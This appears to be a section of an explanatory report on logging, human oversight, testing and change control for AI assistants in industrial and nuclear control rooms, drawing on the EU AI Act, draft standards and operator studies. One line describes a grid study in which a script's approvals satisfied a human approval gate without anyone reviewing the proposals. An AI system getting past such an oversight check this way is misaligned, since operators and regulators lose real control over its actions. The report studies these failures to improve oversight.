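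The presumption that a system complies with the AI Act will come from following the European standard, which, as Smith explains, maps its requirements to the Act. Following ISO/IEC 24970 alone will not create that presumption. The catalogue entry for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft of EN 18229-1, lists a planned publication date of 30 May 2027. If neither date slips again, vendors would then have about six months before the infrastructure rules apply.

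Owners can already draw on the drafts when writing purchase contracts. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrotechnical association, lists three triggers for logging in the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970: routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The human oversight trigger covers interventions by users or operators, so a log that followed the draft would record more about people than Article 12 expressly requires. The draft also covers failed operations, retries and fallbacks, and includes user identities "where privacy permits".

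CEN's draft has stricter rules than Article 19 on how long to keep logs. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the logs must be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For most assistants that explain alarms at a major-hazard plant, that would be much longer than six months.

The same draft counts an expected change that does not happen as an event. This is useful in a control room, where an important failure can be that something did not happen. An assistant's log should show questions it never answered, data feeds that stopped updating and recommendations that nobody acted on. A system that creates a record only when an operator clicks "accept" would miss all of these.

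CISA and its partners currently give the most direct advice for operational technology, and it is voluntary. They recommend logging timestamps, inputs and outputs, and giving the AI an identity separate from those of users and machines. If an assistant works under the operator's login, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the operator or the assistant searched for a document or proposed a setpoint.

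### A review record for the separator

The table continues the fictional separator alarm example from the better answer above. The right-hand column assumes that the assistant is high-risk under the AI Act. "Probably" means that Article 12 does not name the field, but the article's purposes would be hard to achieve without it.

| Field | Entry | Does a rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Why is the level high, and what should I do next?", 02:14:02 | Probably, Article 12 |
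| Plant state | Level 81% and rising; separate gauge 80%; outlet valve ordered fully open but measured at 20% | Probably, Article 12 |
| Model version | Assistant release 4.2 and the exact version of its language model | Probably, Article 12 |
| Document versions | Procedure SEP-12, revision 7; vessel drawing, revision 3 | Good practice |
| Answer | The full text as displayed, 02:14:10 | Probably, Article 12 |
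| Sources | SEP-12, step 3; four instrument readings; stuck valve marked as inferred | Good practice |
| Decision | Operator 17 accepted step 3 and left the cause open, 02:14:50 | Good practice |
| Reason | "Both level readings agree" | Good practice, but US pipeline companies must justify departures from control-room procedures |
| Action | Inlet flow reduced from 100 to 80, 02:15:02 | Good practice, but US oil pipelines must record abnormal operation |
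| Outcome | Level peaked at 84% and fell; a technician found the valve jammed at 03:10 | Good practice, unless the event requires an incident report |

CEN's draft supports the "probably" entries. It defines traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct how the system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose. This requires records of inputs, outputs and version numbers, but not of the operator's reason for accepting the advice, which is often what an investigator most wants to know.

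These rules do not require records of document versions and sources, but without such records the owner could not prove whether the assistant had relied on the current procedure or a withdrawn one.

Software should fill in the first six fields automatically. The action should come from the control system's history, because an operator who entered 90 by mistake may still write "reduced flow to 80" in the record. This works only if the clocks on the assistant's server and the control system agree. If they differ by one minute, the record above could show the operator reducing the flow before the assistant had answered.

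### What an approval proves

A further line in the record, such as "Operator 17 clicked accept, 02:14:50", would show only that someone using that login accepted that answer at that moment. If the crew shares a login, it would not identify the person. It also would not show that the person read the answer, understood it or compared it with the instruments.

In the Greek grid study, a script's approvals satisfied the gate although nobody had considered any of the proposals.

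*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough for compliance where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, which these logs do not capture. The paper proposes recording when authority passes from one party to another, when a person exercises oversight, who owns the final decision, and whether the AI's actual role matches its declared one.

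This is one reading of Article 12, and the paper's examples are an invented hiring process and a court case involving an airline, not a control room. Still, comparing declared and actual roles would have been valuable at Marshall, where the analyst went well beyond his formal job. If a plant's records show that operators almost never depart from an "advisory" assistant's advice, the owner has reason to ask whether "advisory" is still accurate.

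Other data can strengthen an approval record, although each kind is easy to misread.

**Time spent** is better evidence of a careless review than of a careful one. At 240 words a minute, a 120-word answer takes 30 seconds to read, so an operator who accepts it after two seconds has not read it all. If the operator takes a minute, they may have studied the answer or been busy with something else.

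A record of **sources opened** shows only that a document appeared on the screen. A careful operator has no reason to open one if the display already gives the approved step in full, as it should. The operator may also have checked a gauge on another screen. The control system can sometimes log which screens were opened, but not whether the operator glanced at one that was already open.

**Rejection rates** mean little until someone has measured how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose later checks find that 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, and operators rejected 10. They then accepted at least 40 wrong recommendations. Even if they had rejected 50, those could all have been good recommendations, and they would have accepted every wrong one. The share of wrong recommendations that operators rejected is more useful, because it measures how often human review catches errors.

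All three measures become less informative once operators know that managers judge them by the results, because an operator can easily open a source without reading it or wait 30 seconds before clicking. The measures are more useful for finding faults in the assistant and its display, using data from many shifts. If most operators accept a certain type of answer within two seconds, those answers may be too long to read during an alarm.

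### Keeping records during an upset

Keeping records takes operators' time when they have the least to spare. If an operator receives 12 recommendations in a ten-minute upset and spends 15 seconds explaining each decision, the explanations take three of the ten minutes, which few owners could justify.

Software can collect most of the record without any work from the operator. For the rest, the operator could choose from a few short reasons, such as "agrees with instruments", or speak a note aloud. A fuller explanation can wait until the plant is stable, but the record should show when it was written, because people who know how an event ended may remember their reasons differently. A missing reason should never prevent an operator from acting, especially from shutting the plant down.

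Owners can also keep more detailed records for riskier uses. The automatic log is enough for a pump manual search, while advice on an alarm that the owner counts as a protection layer justifies the full review record, and there should be few such alarms.

### Surveillance and blame

A record of what each operator asked, how long they hesitated and how often they disagreed with the assistant is also a detailed record of that employee's behaviour. Operators may fear that managers will use it to rank them, or that after an accident it will be used to blame them for either following bad advice or rejecting good advice.

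This is a safety problem as well as a fairness problem. An operator who expects blame for disagreeing with the assistant may accept its advice as self-protection. Another may stop asking questions that could look ignorant, or may ask a colleague instead because that conversation isn't logged. These responses make the record less accurate where an investigator needs it.

Control rooms already log operators' actions and often record their calls. A record of operators' exchanges with an AI assistant goes further because it also contains their doubts and hesitations, but it can protect them too. Without it, an investigation may find only that someone opened the wrong valve, and miss that the assistant recommended the valve, presented a guess as a fact and left 40 seconds to decide.

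That protection depends on who can use the record and for what. Under the Machinery Regulation, logs are kept "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. An owner could similarly restrict its records by replacing names with codes in routine analysis, revealing them only in an incident investigation, and ruling out discipline based on review times or rejection rates. Names could also be deleted sooner than the technical data where the law allows it. US aviation has a comparable arrangement. When an airline has an approved programme for analysing routine flight data, the regulator generally does not use that data for enforcement, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

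The AI Act also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It lists AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, so an owner who fed the review records into software that scores operators could end up with a second high-risk system.

No company policy can keep the records from a court or prosecutor. Owners should tell operators this before the assistant goes into service, and agree with them in writing on the other limits.

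## What must human oversight consist of, and does it work?

Human oversight should stop bad advice from causing an accident. The EU AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems but sets no minimum for how many errors the overseer must catch. In experiments, good advice has generally made people faster and reduced their workload. Much less is known about what control-room operators do when the advice is wrong.

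### What the rules require

Article 14 of the AI Act covers the design of high-risk systems. The vendor must enable the people who oversee the system to do five things:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
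- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 14* mentions automation bias "in particular" for systems that provide information or recommendations for people's decisions, as an operator assistant does. But an operator can be aware of automation bias and still follow bad advice, so a warning on the screen is weak evidence of effective oversight.

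The stop function is easy to provide for an assistant that cannot operate the controls, because closing the assistant leaves the plant running as before. It is harder to ensure that the crew can still do its work without the assistant.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that oversight is also meant for the risks that remain after the vendor has met the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy, risk management and data quality. A vendor therefore can't excuse an inaccurate assistant by arguing that the operator will catch its mistakes.

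Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires the plant owner to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* calls a stop button the minimum and says overseers must also understand the system and be able to intervene. Articles 14 and 26(2) apply only to high-risk assistants.

More detailed guidance is still in draft. ISO/IEC 42105 will give organisations of all types guidance on controlling and monitoring AI systems. The draft reached its enquiry stage on 24 November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), with the German consultation ending on 16 February 2026 (DIN, *ISO/IEC DIS 42105*, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42105* (2025) lists the same draft. A European draft from CEN, EN 18229-3, goes further by including requirements as well as guidance, mainly for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service.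 This draft is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to settle how long an operator needs to check advice during an alarm.

### How supervision is supposed to work

NCC Group's report for ONR names three main factors that determine how much supervision an AI system needs. The first is how serious a failure would be and how well the rest of the plant could tolerate it. The second is autonomy, because people find it harder to detect and control failures as the AI does more by itself. If they can't keep adequate control, the owner may have to reduce the AI's autonomy. The third is the interface, including the logs and procedures that help operators question an output.

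The report also describes three arrangements for human oversight. With a human in command, the AI acts only on request and performs only specified tasks. With a human in the loop, a person mediates all of the AI's decisions, or the key ones. With a human on the loop, a person supervises the AI and steps in when necessary. An assistant that answers only when the operator asks is closest to the first arrangement, while one that sends unrequested recommendations for approval is closer to the second.

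NCC Group considers a human in the loop the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses, and suggests a human in command for more critical uses or while a new system is on trial. It warns that a human in the loop may not suit rapid decisions, which is a serious problem for an assistant whose advice matters most during an alarm.

After the AI makes a mistake, people have to turn a vague suspicion into a lasting correction. The table applies NCC Group's steps to a case where the assistant wrongly concludes that the separator's level sensors have drifted.

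| Step | What people do | At the separator |
|---|---|---|
| Problem detection | Suspect that something may be wrong | The operator doubts that both sensors have drifted |
| Problem indication | Tell someone who can look into it | The operator tells the shift supervisor |
| Error detection | Establish that there is an error | A separate gauge also shows a high level |
| Error indication | Report the error to someone who can act on it | The supervisor tells the engineer responsible for the assistant |
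| Error investigation | Examine the system and its behaviour | The engineer checks which records the assistant used |
| Error explanation | Locate the error and its cause | The assistant used another vessel's calibration record |
| Error control | Stop the error from causing more harm | The crew stops using the assistant for this vessel |
| Error correction | Change the system so that the error does not recur | The owner corrects the records and tests the change |

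During an alarm, the crew should not work through the steps in this order. Once the gauge contradicts the assistant, the operator can ignore the advice and follow the procedure. The engineer can find out the next day why the assistant was wrong.

Human oversight depends on someone suspecting that the system is wrong. NCC Group finds that this depends greatly on the operator's experience, and that a wrong but plausible answer may show no sign of error. It wants operators to challenge the system whenever they are uncertain, even if the investigation then finds no fault. If the owner treats such challenges as wasted time, operators will probably make fewer of them.

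### Five conditions an owner can check

Together, the AI Act and NCC Group suggest five conditions that an owner can test before relying on human oversight, though neither sets a threshold for passing.

| Condition | A practical check |
|---|---|
| Time | In a simulator, the crew reads the advice, checks it and still completes the alarm response before the deadline |
| Independent information | For each kind of advice, engineers can name a reading or document that would expose an error and that did not come through the assistant |
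| Competence | The operator can diagnose the same alarm without the assistant and describe where the assistant is unreliable |
| Authority | The operator can reject the advice or stop the plant without asking permission, and does so in exercises when a senior colleague disagrees |
| Working without the assistant | The instructor switches it off during an exercise, and the crew finishes the task with the normal instruments and procedures |

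The competence condition is demanding. NCC Group says operators need to know, among other things, how AI systems fail, how to judge data and how ambiguous language can cause a model to make errors. It also expects them to be able to perform the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools, which a short course on the assistant's screens would not teach.

Written authority isn't enough either. The operator at Marshall had it, and the team still followed the analyst. An exercise in which a supervisor defends the assistant's wrong advice would test this condition much better than a signed policy would.

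If one of these conditions fails, the others may not make up for it. Even an expert can do little to check an answer in 20 seconds, and having ten minutes does not help much if every screen shows the same faulty reading.

### What experiments with operators found

The most relevant experiments come from an EU-funded project on collaborative intelligence for safety-critical systems, which built a simulated formaldehyde plant. *Managing the unexpected* reports on 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering master's students with an average age of 25. The researchers divided them into four groups and gave each group more support than the one before:

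1. basic alarms and paper procedures;
2. the same, with alarms sorted by priority;
3. prioritised alarms, with procedures on the screen;
4. the same as the third group, plus an AI system.

The AI detected faults early, explained their possible consequences and gave a shortened procedure that adapted to the state of the plant. It combined a cause-and-effect model built from expert knowledge with software that had learned to control the process by trial and error, and it was not a language model.

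Each participant faced three faults. The first was a failed pressure controller on a methanol tank, and the second was the loss of the tank's main nitrogen supply. The third disabled the reactor's temperature control and set off a flood of alarms, and the participant had to keep the plant running for 18 minutes.

The final analysis covered 87 people. In the first two scenarios, those with AI reacted and recovered faster than those with only on-screen procedures, and they had fewer alarms. In the second scenario, they also set the controls more accurately and had better outcomes. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference between the two groups was that people with AI acknowledged more alarms.

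The AI group's error rate did not differ significantly in any scenario. With 21 people in each of these groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement or harm. The AI group's better "overall performance" in the first two scenarios adds little evidence, because the researchers derived that score from recovery time.

Sorting the alarms by priority may have helped more when the plant was in trouble. During the flood, the group with prioritised alarms had a lower error rate than the group with basic alarms (p = 0.034). This was one of about 30 comparisons between those groups, so the result could be due to chance. It is still a good reason for an owner to fix the alarm system before buying an assistant to explain the alarms.

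*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) used data from 47 participants in the same project to compare people with and without the AI. The AI group was again faster, reported a lower workload and opened fewer plant screens. Overall recovery was nearly the same in both groups. Eye tracking showed that people with the AI looked more at its suggestions and less at the procedure.

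The AI group scored lower on the questionnaires about situational awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening in the plant. The paper's abstract reports an increase, which contradicts its own comparison of the two groups. Within the AI group, people who followed the suggestions more closely scored higher on one measure of awareness, so the effect is not settled. The two papers probably share many participants, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

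Abbas and colleagues summarise an earlier nuclear-plant experiment in which 32 graduate students used software that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The software reduced errors and decision time by 25% each, increased the accuracy of decisions by 18% and lowered mental workload. This is better evidence of fewer errors than the formaldehyde experiment provides, but the participants were students whose backgrounds were similar to those of new operators, not a working crew.

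Grid operators at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and much of Germany's, use GridOptions, a tool that recommends ways to prevent overloaded lines during the next 24 hours. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of GridOptions with all eight of its users in the control room, as part of the EU project AI4REALNET.

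Each of the eight operators worked through 11 small tasks. Four completed every task without help, two had a question about the last few, and two needed help more often. Three operators also rated workload and usability and gave the tool almost perfect scores, but the researchers had chosen two of them because they had performed so well. Trust was more moderate, at 69 out of 100 across all eight.

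These results show that experienced operators can learn and use such a tool, but not that they would catch its mistakes, because the test included no poor advice. Viebahn and colleagues also note that results might differ in a stressful situation. The project's later report in CORDIS, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, runs to September 2025. It describes 62 performance measures, 12 scenarios and plans for measuring trust and workload, but gives no results from trials with operators.

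The grid study is also weak evidence about alarms, because success with a planning tool doesn't show that an assistant would help an operator who must act quickly, such as when a vessel is filling. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026), operators at TenneT described their reasoning aloud as they worked. When planning a day ahead, they had time to compare plans for different forecasts. Close to real time, the forecast was more certain, but they needed a single workable plan quickly.

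### What happens when the advice is wrong

The formaldehyde experiment treated the AI's suggested control values as essentially optimal, so following them closely was correct. Most evidence on how people respond to bad advice comes from outside control rooms.

One of the larger recent studies involved 450 nursing students, 12 licensed nurses and ten past patient cases (Labroots, *Human Performance Collapses When AI Is Wrong*, 2025). Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that inaccurate AI was linked to bad decisions, and that good AI performance and brief training were not enough to ensure safety. The researchers want organisations to test the AI and its users together, with good, mediocre and poor AI performance. Because only 12 participants were licensed nurses, the study provides little evidence about experienced staff.

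*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found much less reliance on wrong advice. Participants made their own identification before seeing the AI's recommendation. People at the US Military Academy at West Point then switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases, and members of the general public did so in 3.9%. The experiment did not measure whether people missed a problem because the AI had failed to mention it.

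*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) summarises older research on conventional automation in which people used a very reliable but imperfect aid. They missed 55% of the events that the aid failed to report and followed its wrong instructions almost every time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds evidence of automation bias with newer AI, including in medical diagnosis, but notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

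This range affects the earlier separator calculation, which assumed that operators follow wrong advice 60% of the time. These studies suggest anything from under 10% to nearly 100%. Suppose the assistant is wrong in 10% of events, and its correct advice prevents half of the failures that would otherwise occur. Without the assistant, the operator fails in 10% of events.

| Share of wrong advice that operators follow | Operator failure |
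|---|---|
| 9% | 0.063 |
| 50% | 0.1 |
| 100% | 0.145 |

The same software helps if operators reject more than half of its bad advice and does harm if they reject less. An owner cannot tell from these studies whether operators in a particular control room reject enough of the bad advice.

### Safeguard or formality?

The case for relying on operators as a safeguard rests on their expertise. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. In three other studies with experts and realistic tasks, the evidence for bias was much weaker.

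Applying the worst laboratory results directly to control-room operators would be a mistake. Operators are experts with a strong reason to be careful, since an accident could injure them. Unlike an online worker judging a stranger's case file, they also have instruments that the assistant does not control.

The opposing argument is that review becomes a formality as the assistant improves. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes a paradox in which more accurate systems are harder to supervise, because people trust them more and so are less likely to notice when they fail.

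Operators would get little practice at catching the assistant's errors. Suppose an operator asks it 720 questions a year and it gets one in 200 wrong. The operator would see three or four wrong answers a year, some of them about trivial matters. If the vendor made the assistant ten times more accurate, the operator would see one about every three years. Fewer errors are welcome, but an operator who has checked hundreds of correct answers has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

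Skills may fade at the same time. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* describes a study in which students who used generative AI did better in practice sessions but scored 17% worse in exams without it than students who had never used it. Those students were still learning, but experienced operators would be losing a skill they already have, which may happen more slowly. The result is more worrying for new operators, who are also the people plants most want to help.

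The evidence about experts is the more relevant of the two, but it covers mostly calm work and doesn't show how people will behave after five years with a reliable assistant. Owners can reasonably treat the operator as a safeguard against bad advice if the five conditions hold and recent exercises confirm it. Without such exercises, the safety analysis should assume that operators will follow much of the bad advice.

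### Which remedies are worth trying?

**Showing evidence before advice** gives operators a chance to form their own view. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the recommendation, which may help explain why few of them switched to a wrong one. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) cites work by Gajos and colleagues, who found that "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept an answer, can reduce overreliance.

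A milder version tells the operator where to look but not what to do. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* calls guidance on where to look an attention signal and guidance on what to do an action signal. At the separator, an attention signal might read "outlet valve position does not match its command". The operator then has to work out what the mismatch means, which keeps the skill in use.

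NCC Group suggests a further step, in which the operator decides first and the AI gives a warning only if its result differs. This seems well suited to repetitive work, where people make slips. However, operators may ignore the warnings if they distrust the AI, or become careless if they expect it to catch every mistake.

All of these designs take time. For decisions that can wait, such as whether to postpone a repair, the assistant can withhold its recommendation until the operator has recorded a view. During an urgent alarm, the assistant should withhold only its diagnosis, and provide it when the operator asks.

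An owner can test which display works best. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) provides a useful design from emergency medicine. Each participant handled 12 cases: three without AI, three with information from the AI, and six with information and recommendations. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time, so the researchers could see how people responded to its errors. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) offer suitable measures for a grid control room in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*. They record how long the operator takes, how many changes he or she makes and how far the grid still exceeds its limits, and use heart rate to estimate mental effort. They had tried the method on only one pilot participant.

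**Practice with seeded errors** helps crews learn to catch the assistant's mistakes when real ones are too rare to provide enough practice. The instructor makes the simulator's assistant give a few wrong answers and counts how many the crew catches. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert. A plant should seed errors only in a simulator, because a wrong answer during real operation could cause an accident.

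The seeded errors have to resemble the assistant's real ones. A plausible diagnosis based on the wrong sensor is much better practice than an absurd answer, which would teach operators only to spot absurdity. The owner also needs enough seeded errors to draw a conclusion. Operators who catch ten out of ten could still miss about a quarter of such errors in the long run. To show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten, they would have to catch 29 out of 29.

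**Regular work without the assistant** should slow the loss of skill and shows whether the crew can manage when the assistant is unavailable. Before the assistant goes into service, an owner should measure how quickly and accurately operators diagnose alarms, because this baseline cannot be reconstructed later. If unaided performance then drops, the owner can schedule more unaided practice or limit the assistant to fewer alarms. For alarms that count as protection layers, simulator exercises are safer than turning off the assistant during a live shift.

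A second reviewer helps only if that person looks at different evidence. If two reviewers each miss 40% of wrong answers and their misses are independent, 16% of wrong answers will get past both. If the second reviewer reads the same screen and defers to the first, 40% will still get past both, and each may be less careful because the other is checking.

The AI Act requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, not for infrastructure. In a control room at night, a second qualified person may not be free in the few minutes available to respond to an alarm. Confirmation by a second person is much more practical for slower decisions that are harder to undo, such as bypassing the separator's trip. That person should see the assistant's answer only after reaching a conclusion from other evidence.

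## How is an assistant tested, approved and kept up to date?

Before operators start using an assistant, the plant owner has to decide whether the plant will be safe enough with it, and must decide again whenever the model, a procedure or the plant changes. The nuclear industry sets out its reasons for such decisions in a safety case, and its regulators have begun to try using safety cases for AI.

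### What a safety case has to justify

A safety case consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. At the separator, one claim might be that operators with the assistant respond correctly to the high-level alarm at least nine times in ten. The evidence could be simulator results, and the argument would have to show that the simulator is close enough to a real night shift.

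British nuclear plants support the safety case for ordinary software in two ways. The developers show that they followed good practice from the specification onwards, and independent assessors examine the finished system. NCC Group finds that both work poorly for an AI model. Good practice removes faults because developers check each stage of development against the one before, but a trained model has no detailed design to check. The assessors can do little more than ask the model questions and check its answers.

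They can also learn less from those marks than they could with ordinary software. To test a trip set at 90%, engineers can try 89%, 90% and 91% and infer the rest, because they know how the code behaves between those values. But a model that answers one question correctly may fail on a slightly different one.

NCC Group therefore argues that the case must justify the whole system, including the training data, the company that hosts the model, the display, any monitoring software and the people involved. The model will sometimes be wrong, so the owner has to show that the rest of the system can tolerate its errors or catch them in time. The owner still needs some evidence about the model itself, because a tool that is nearly always wrong is useless even if it is harmless. A model's confidence score is poor evidence, because little is known about how well such scores match the chance of being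 right.

The whole-system approach can be abused. NCC Group warns that designers often add a person as a "liability sink", who takes the blame for errors they had little chance of spotting.

A companion study for ONR, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), rates the risk of an AI system by what its errors could affect and how easily someone would notice them.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
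|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are easy to detect | Low | Low | Medium |
| Errors are hard or impossible to detect | Low | Medium | High |

A language model's plausible but wrong answers belong in the bottom row. Adelard lists chat assistants for operators among the systems that could pose minimal risk, but only if the owner makes a solid case that they cannot interfere with safety functions. It adds that an advisory system could still be high-risk if it might mislead operators about critical decisions. An assistant that explains routine alarms might fit the first column, but one that explains an alarm counted as a protection layer would not.

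Adelard expects AI in control rooms to become justifiable only in the last phase of its plan, three to ten years away. It thinks the British nuclear industry is early in the first phase.

### What two trials found missing

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) ran an international trial on a hypothetical AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. In Toronto in October 2025, about 30 regulators, plant owners, vendors and technologists wrote a mock case for the system and looked for weaknesses in it, according to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*.

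The main conclusion in OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* was that explainability alone is insufficient where the safety implications are high. One use the project's participants considered, Nuclear News reports, was justifying operation closer to the plant's limits. An explanation can show which readings led the AI to its conclusion without showing whether the conclusion is right. The participants wanted fixed rules or a physics model to corroborate the AI's output, and tight boundaries to keep the AI within the conditions it was trained for.

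The second trial ran for seven months and covered applications from four British nuclear companies. Regulators and companies drafted parts of an assurance case around three claims: the requirements are well enough defined, the system meets them at the start, and it will continue to meet them (ONR, *Regulatory sandboxing*, 2026).

ONR's descriptions of the applications reveal several shortfalls, although ONR does not itemise them case by case. The table lists them alongside those of the NEA trial.

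| Application | Target | What the case lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies in live plant data (NEA) | None published | Agreed standards for verifying AI and for acceptable uncertainty |
| Finding defects in X-ray images of welds (ONR) | Detect 90% of serious defects, at 95% confidence | Enough real defects to learn from, and any images of normal welds |
| Judging how runny waste sludge is (ONR) | Get at least two of every three drops right | A training dataset, which did not yet exist |
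| Picking out waste items for separate storage (ONR) | No misplaced items, as with the manual process | Accuracy, since the AI detected only about 80% of items |

In the weld example, the developers had no images of normal welds, so they could not measure how often the AI would flag a sound one. The sludge tool is the closest to an operator assistant because it advises a person, who then decides how far to fill a storage container.

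ONR found no fundamental reason these concepts would be incompatible with British regulation, but stresses that this is not a formal regulatory position. All of them used image recognition trained on labelled examples, where a person can usually tell what the right answer was. A language model that answers open questions would be harder to assure. ONR plans to review progress after a year.

Japan took an earlier and more structured approach for oil and chemical plants. Its *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* came out in November 2020, with a second edition in March 2021. The plant owner first defines what the AI should achieve in use, then how well its output must perform, and finally what this requires of the data and the model. The examples include predicting the thickness of pipe walls, which someone can check by measuring the pipe. Both editions predate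 ChatGPT, and the method is much harder to apply to free text, but it is still right to start from the result in the plant.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the assistant gives a wrong answer with probability p. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is 5% or less, a clean run is good evidence that the true failure rate is below p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a simple rule for small values of p:

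p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A single failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half.

| Failure rate to show, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 60 | 95 |
| Below 1% | 300 | 475 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |

The earlier separator calculation suggests a minimum of about 35 test trials without a wrong answer. On its assumptions, the assistant does net harm if it is wrong in more than about 8.5% of events, and it takes about that many error-free trials to rule out such a high error rate.

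Testing against stricter targets soon takes a lot of engineers' time. If an engineer needs five minutes to mark each answer, 3,000 answers take 250 hours. NCC Group doubts that manual marking is practical on a large scale.

Trials also lose their value if the vendor corrects the errors and then retests the assistant on the same questions, because the corrections may work only on those questions. An owner should keep a set of questions that the vendor never sees.

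The Greek grid study shows how much the 3/n rule depends on runs being independent. None of the study's 1,416 runs broke a rule, so the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.2%, in line with the bound that Mylonas and colleagues report. But the runs repeated only 118 tasks, and repeats of one task tend to succeed or fail together. If each task counts only once, the limit rises to about 2.5%. Only 15 of the tasks tested the approval rule, so the limit for that rule, again counting each task once, is about 18%.

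Those limits are probably too pessimistic for the approval gate, because it is fixed software and engineers can also read its code. They cannot check the model's answers by reading code. In a separate set of 590 runs, the main model completed 93.7% of its tasks successfully, so roughly one task in 16 failed even though every rule held.

### Why emergencies need their own tests

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials represent the situations in which operators will use the assistant. Suppose an owner collects 3,000 questions from ordinary shifts and the assistant answers them all correctly. If one question in 1,000 comes from an emergency, the sample contains about three emergency questions. Three correct answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% in emergencies, even though the overall rate appears to be below 0.1%.

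Real emergencies are too rare to provide enough trials. In the separator example, the level control failed dangerously once every ten years, so one plant would need 600 years to collect 60 trials.

Owners therefore have to simulate emergencies and report the results separately for each kind. A score of 60 out of 60 on high-level alarms is far more useful than an average over everything operators ask. The scenarios should include faulty instruments, such as a level sensor that sticks while the vessel fills. NCC Group recommends that data for AI systems cover accident conditions and sensor failures, and accepts that developers may need to include more such cases than normal operation would supply. Simulations still simplify the plant and cover only the emergencies that someone thought of.

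Published evidence can be much thinner than this. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* presents one full scenario for its adviser, a move from idle to power, and some tests with false sensor data. A single success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. The adviser also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

Even that one success is doubtful. The facility was idle, and the adviser received the current readings together with a forecast for the higher power. It treated the difference between them as a fault, reporting that the second loop's low temperatures suggested "inadequate heat transfer", although low temperatures are normal in an idle facility. The paper also credits the adviser with recommending 5% steps and 30-second pauses, but the printed answer recommends only gradual adjustment. Someone other than the developer should therefore mark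 the tests.

### Testing for consistency

A test that asks each question only once can miss inconsistency. An assistant can give different answers to the same question, and operators on different shifts will also word it differently. If an assistant has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly, and each attempt is independent, its chance of answering correctly five times in a row is about 77% (0.95⁵).

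An owner can test for consistency with little effort by writing each test question in several ways, running each version several times, and passing the question only if every answer is right. Each question should then count as one trial in the 3/n calculation, however many times it runs.

### When does an update count as a change?

Test results apply only to the version of the assistant that was tested. According to NCC Group, even the order of the training data can significantly affect a model, so nobody can predict which answers a new version will get wrong. When the model changes, n in the 3/n rule must therefore be counted again from zero.

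In a joint paper quoted by MeriTalk, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators call AI's rapid pace "somewhat antithetical to the slow and methodical change process" of their industry.

In US chemical plants, OSHA's process safety management rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, already requires employers to manage changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. Before making a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any changes it requires to operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before start-up.

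The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. A new pump that meets the old pump's specification qualifies. It would be hard to show that a new language model qualifies, because no specification covers the model's answers. An owner could argue that the rule does not apply to software that only searches manuals, but that argument becomes much weaker once operators use the software to respond to alarms.

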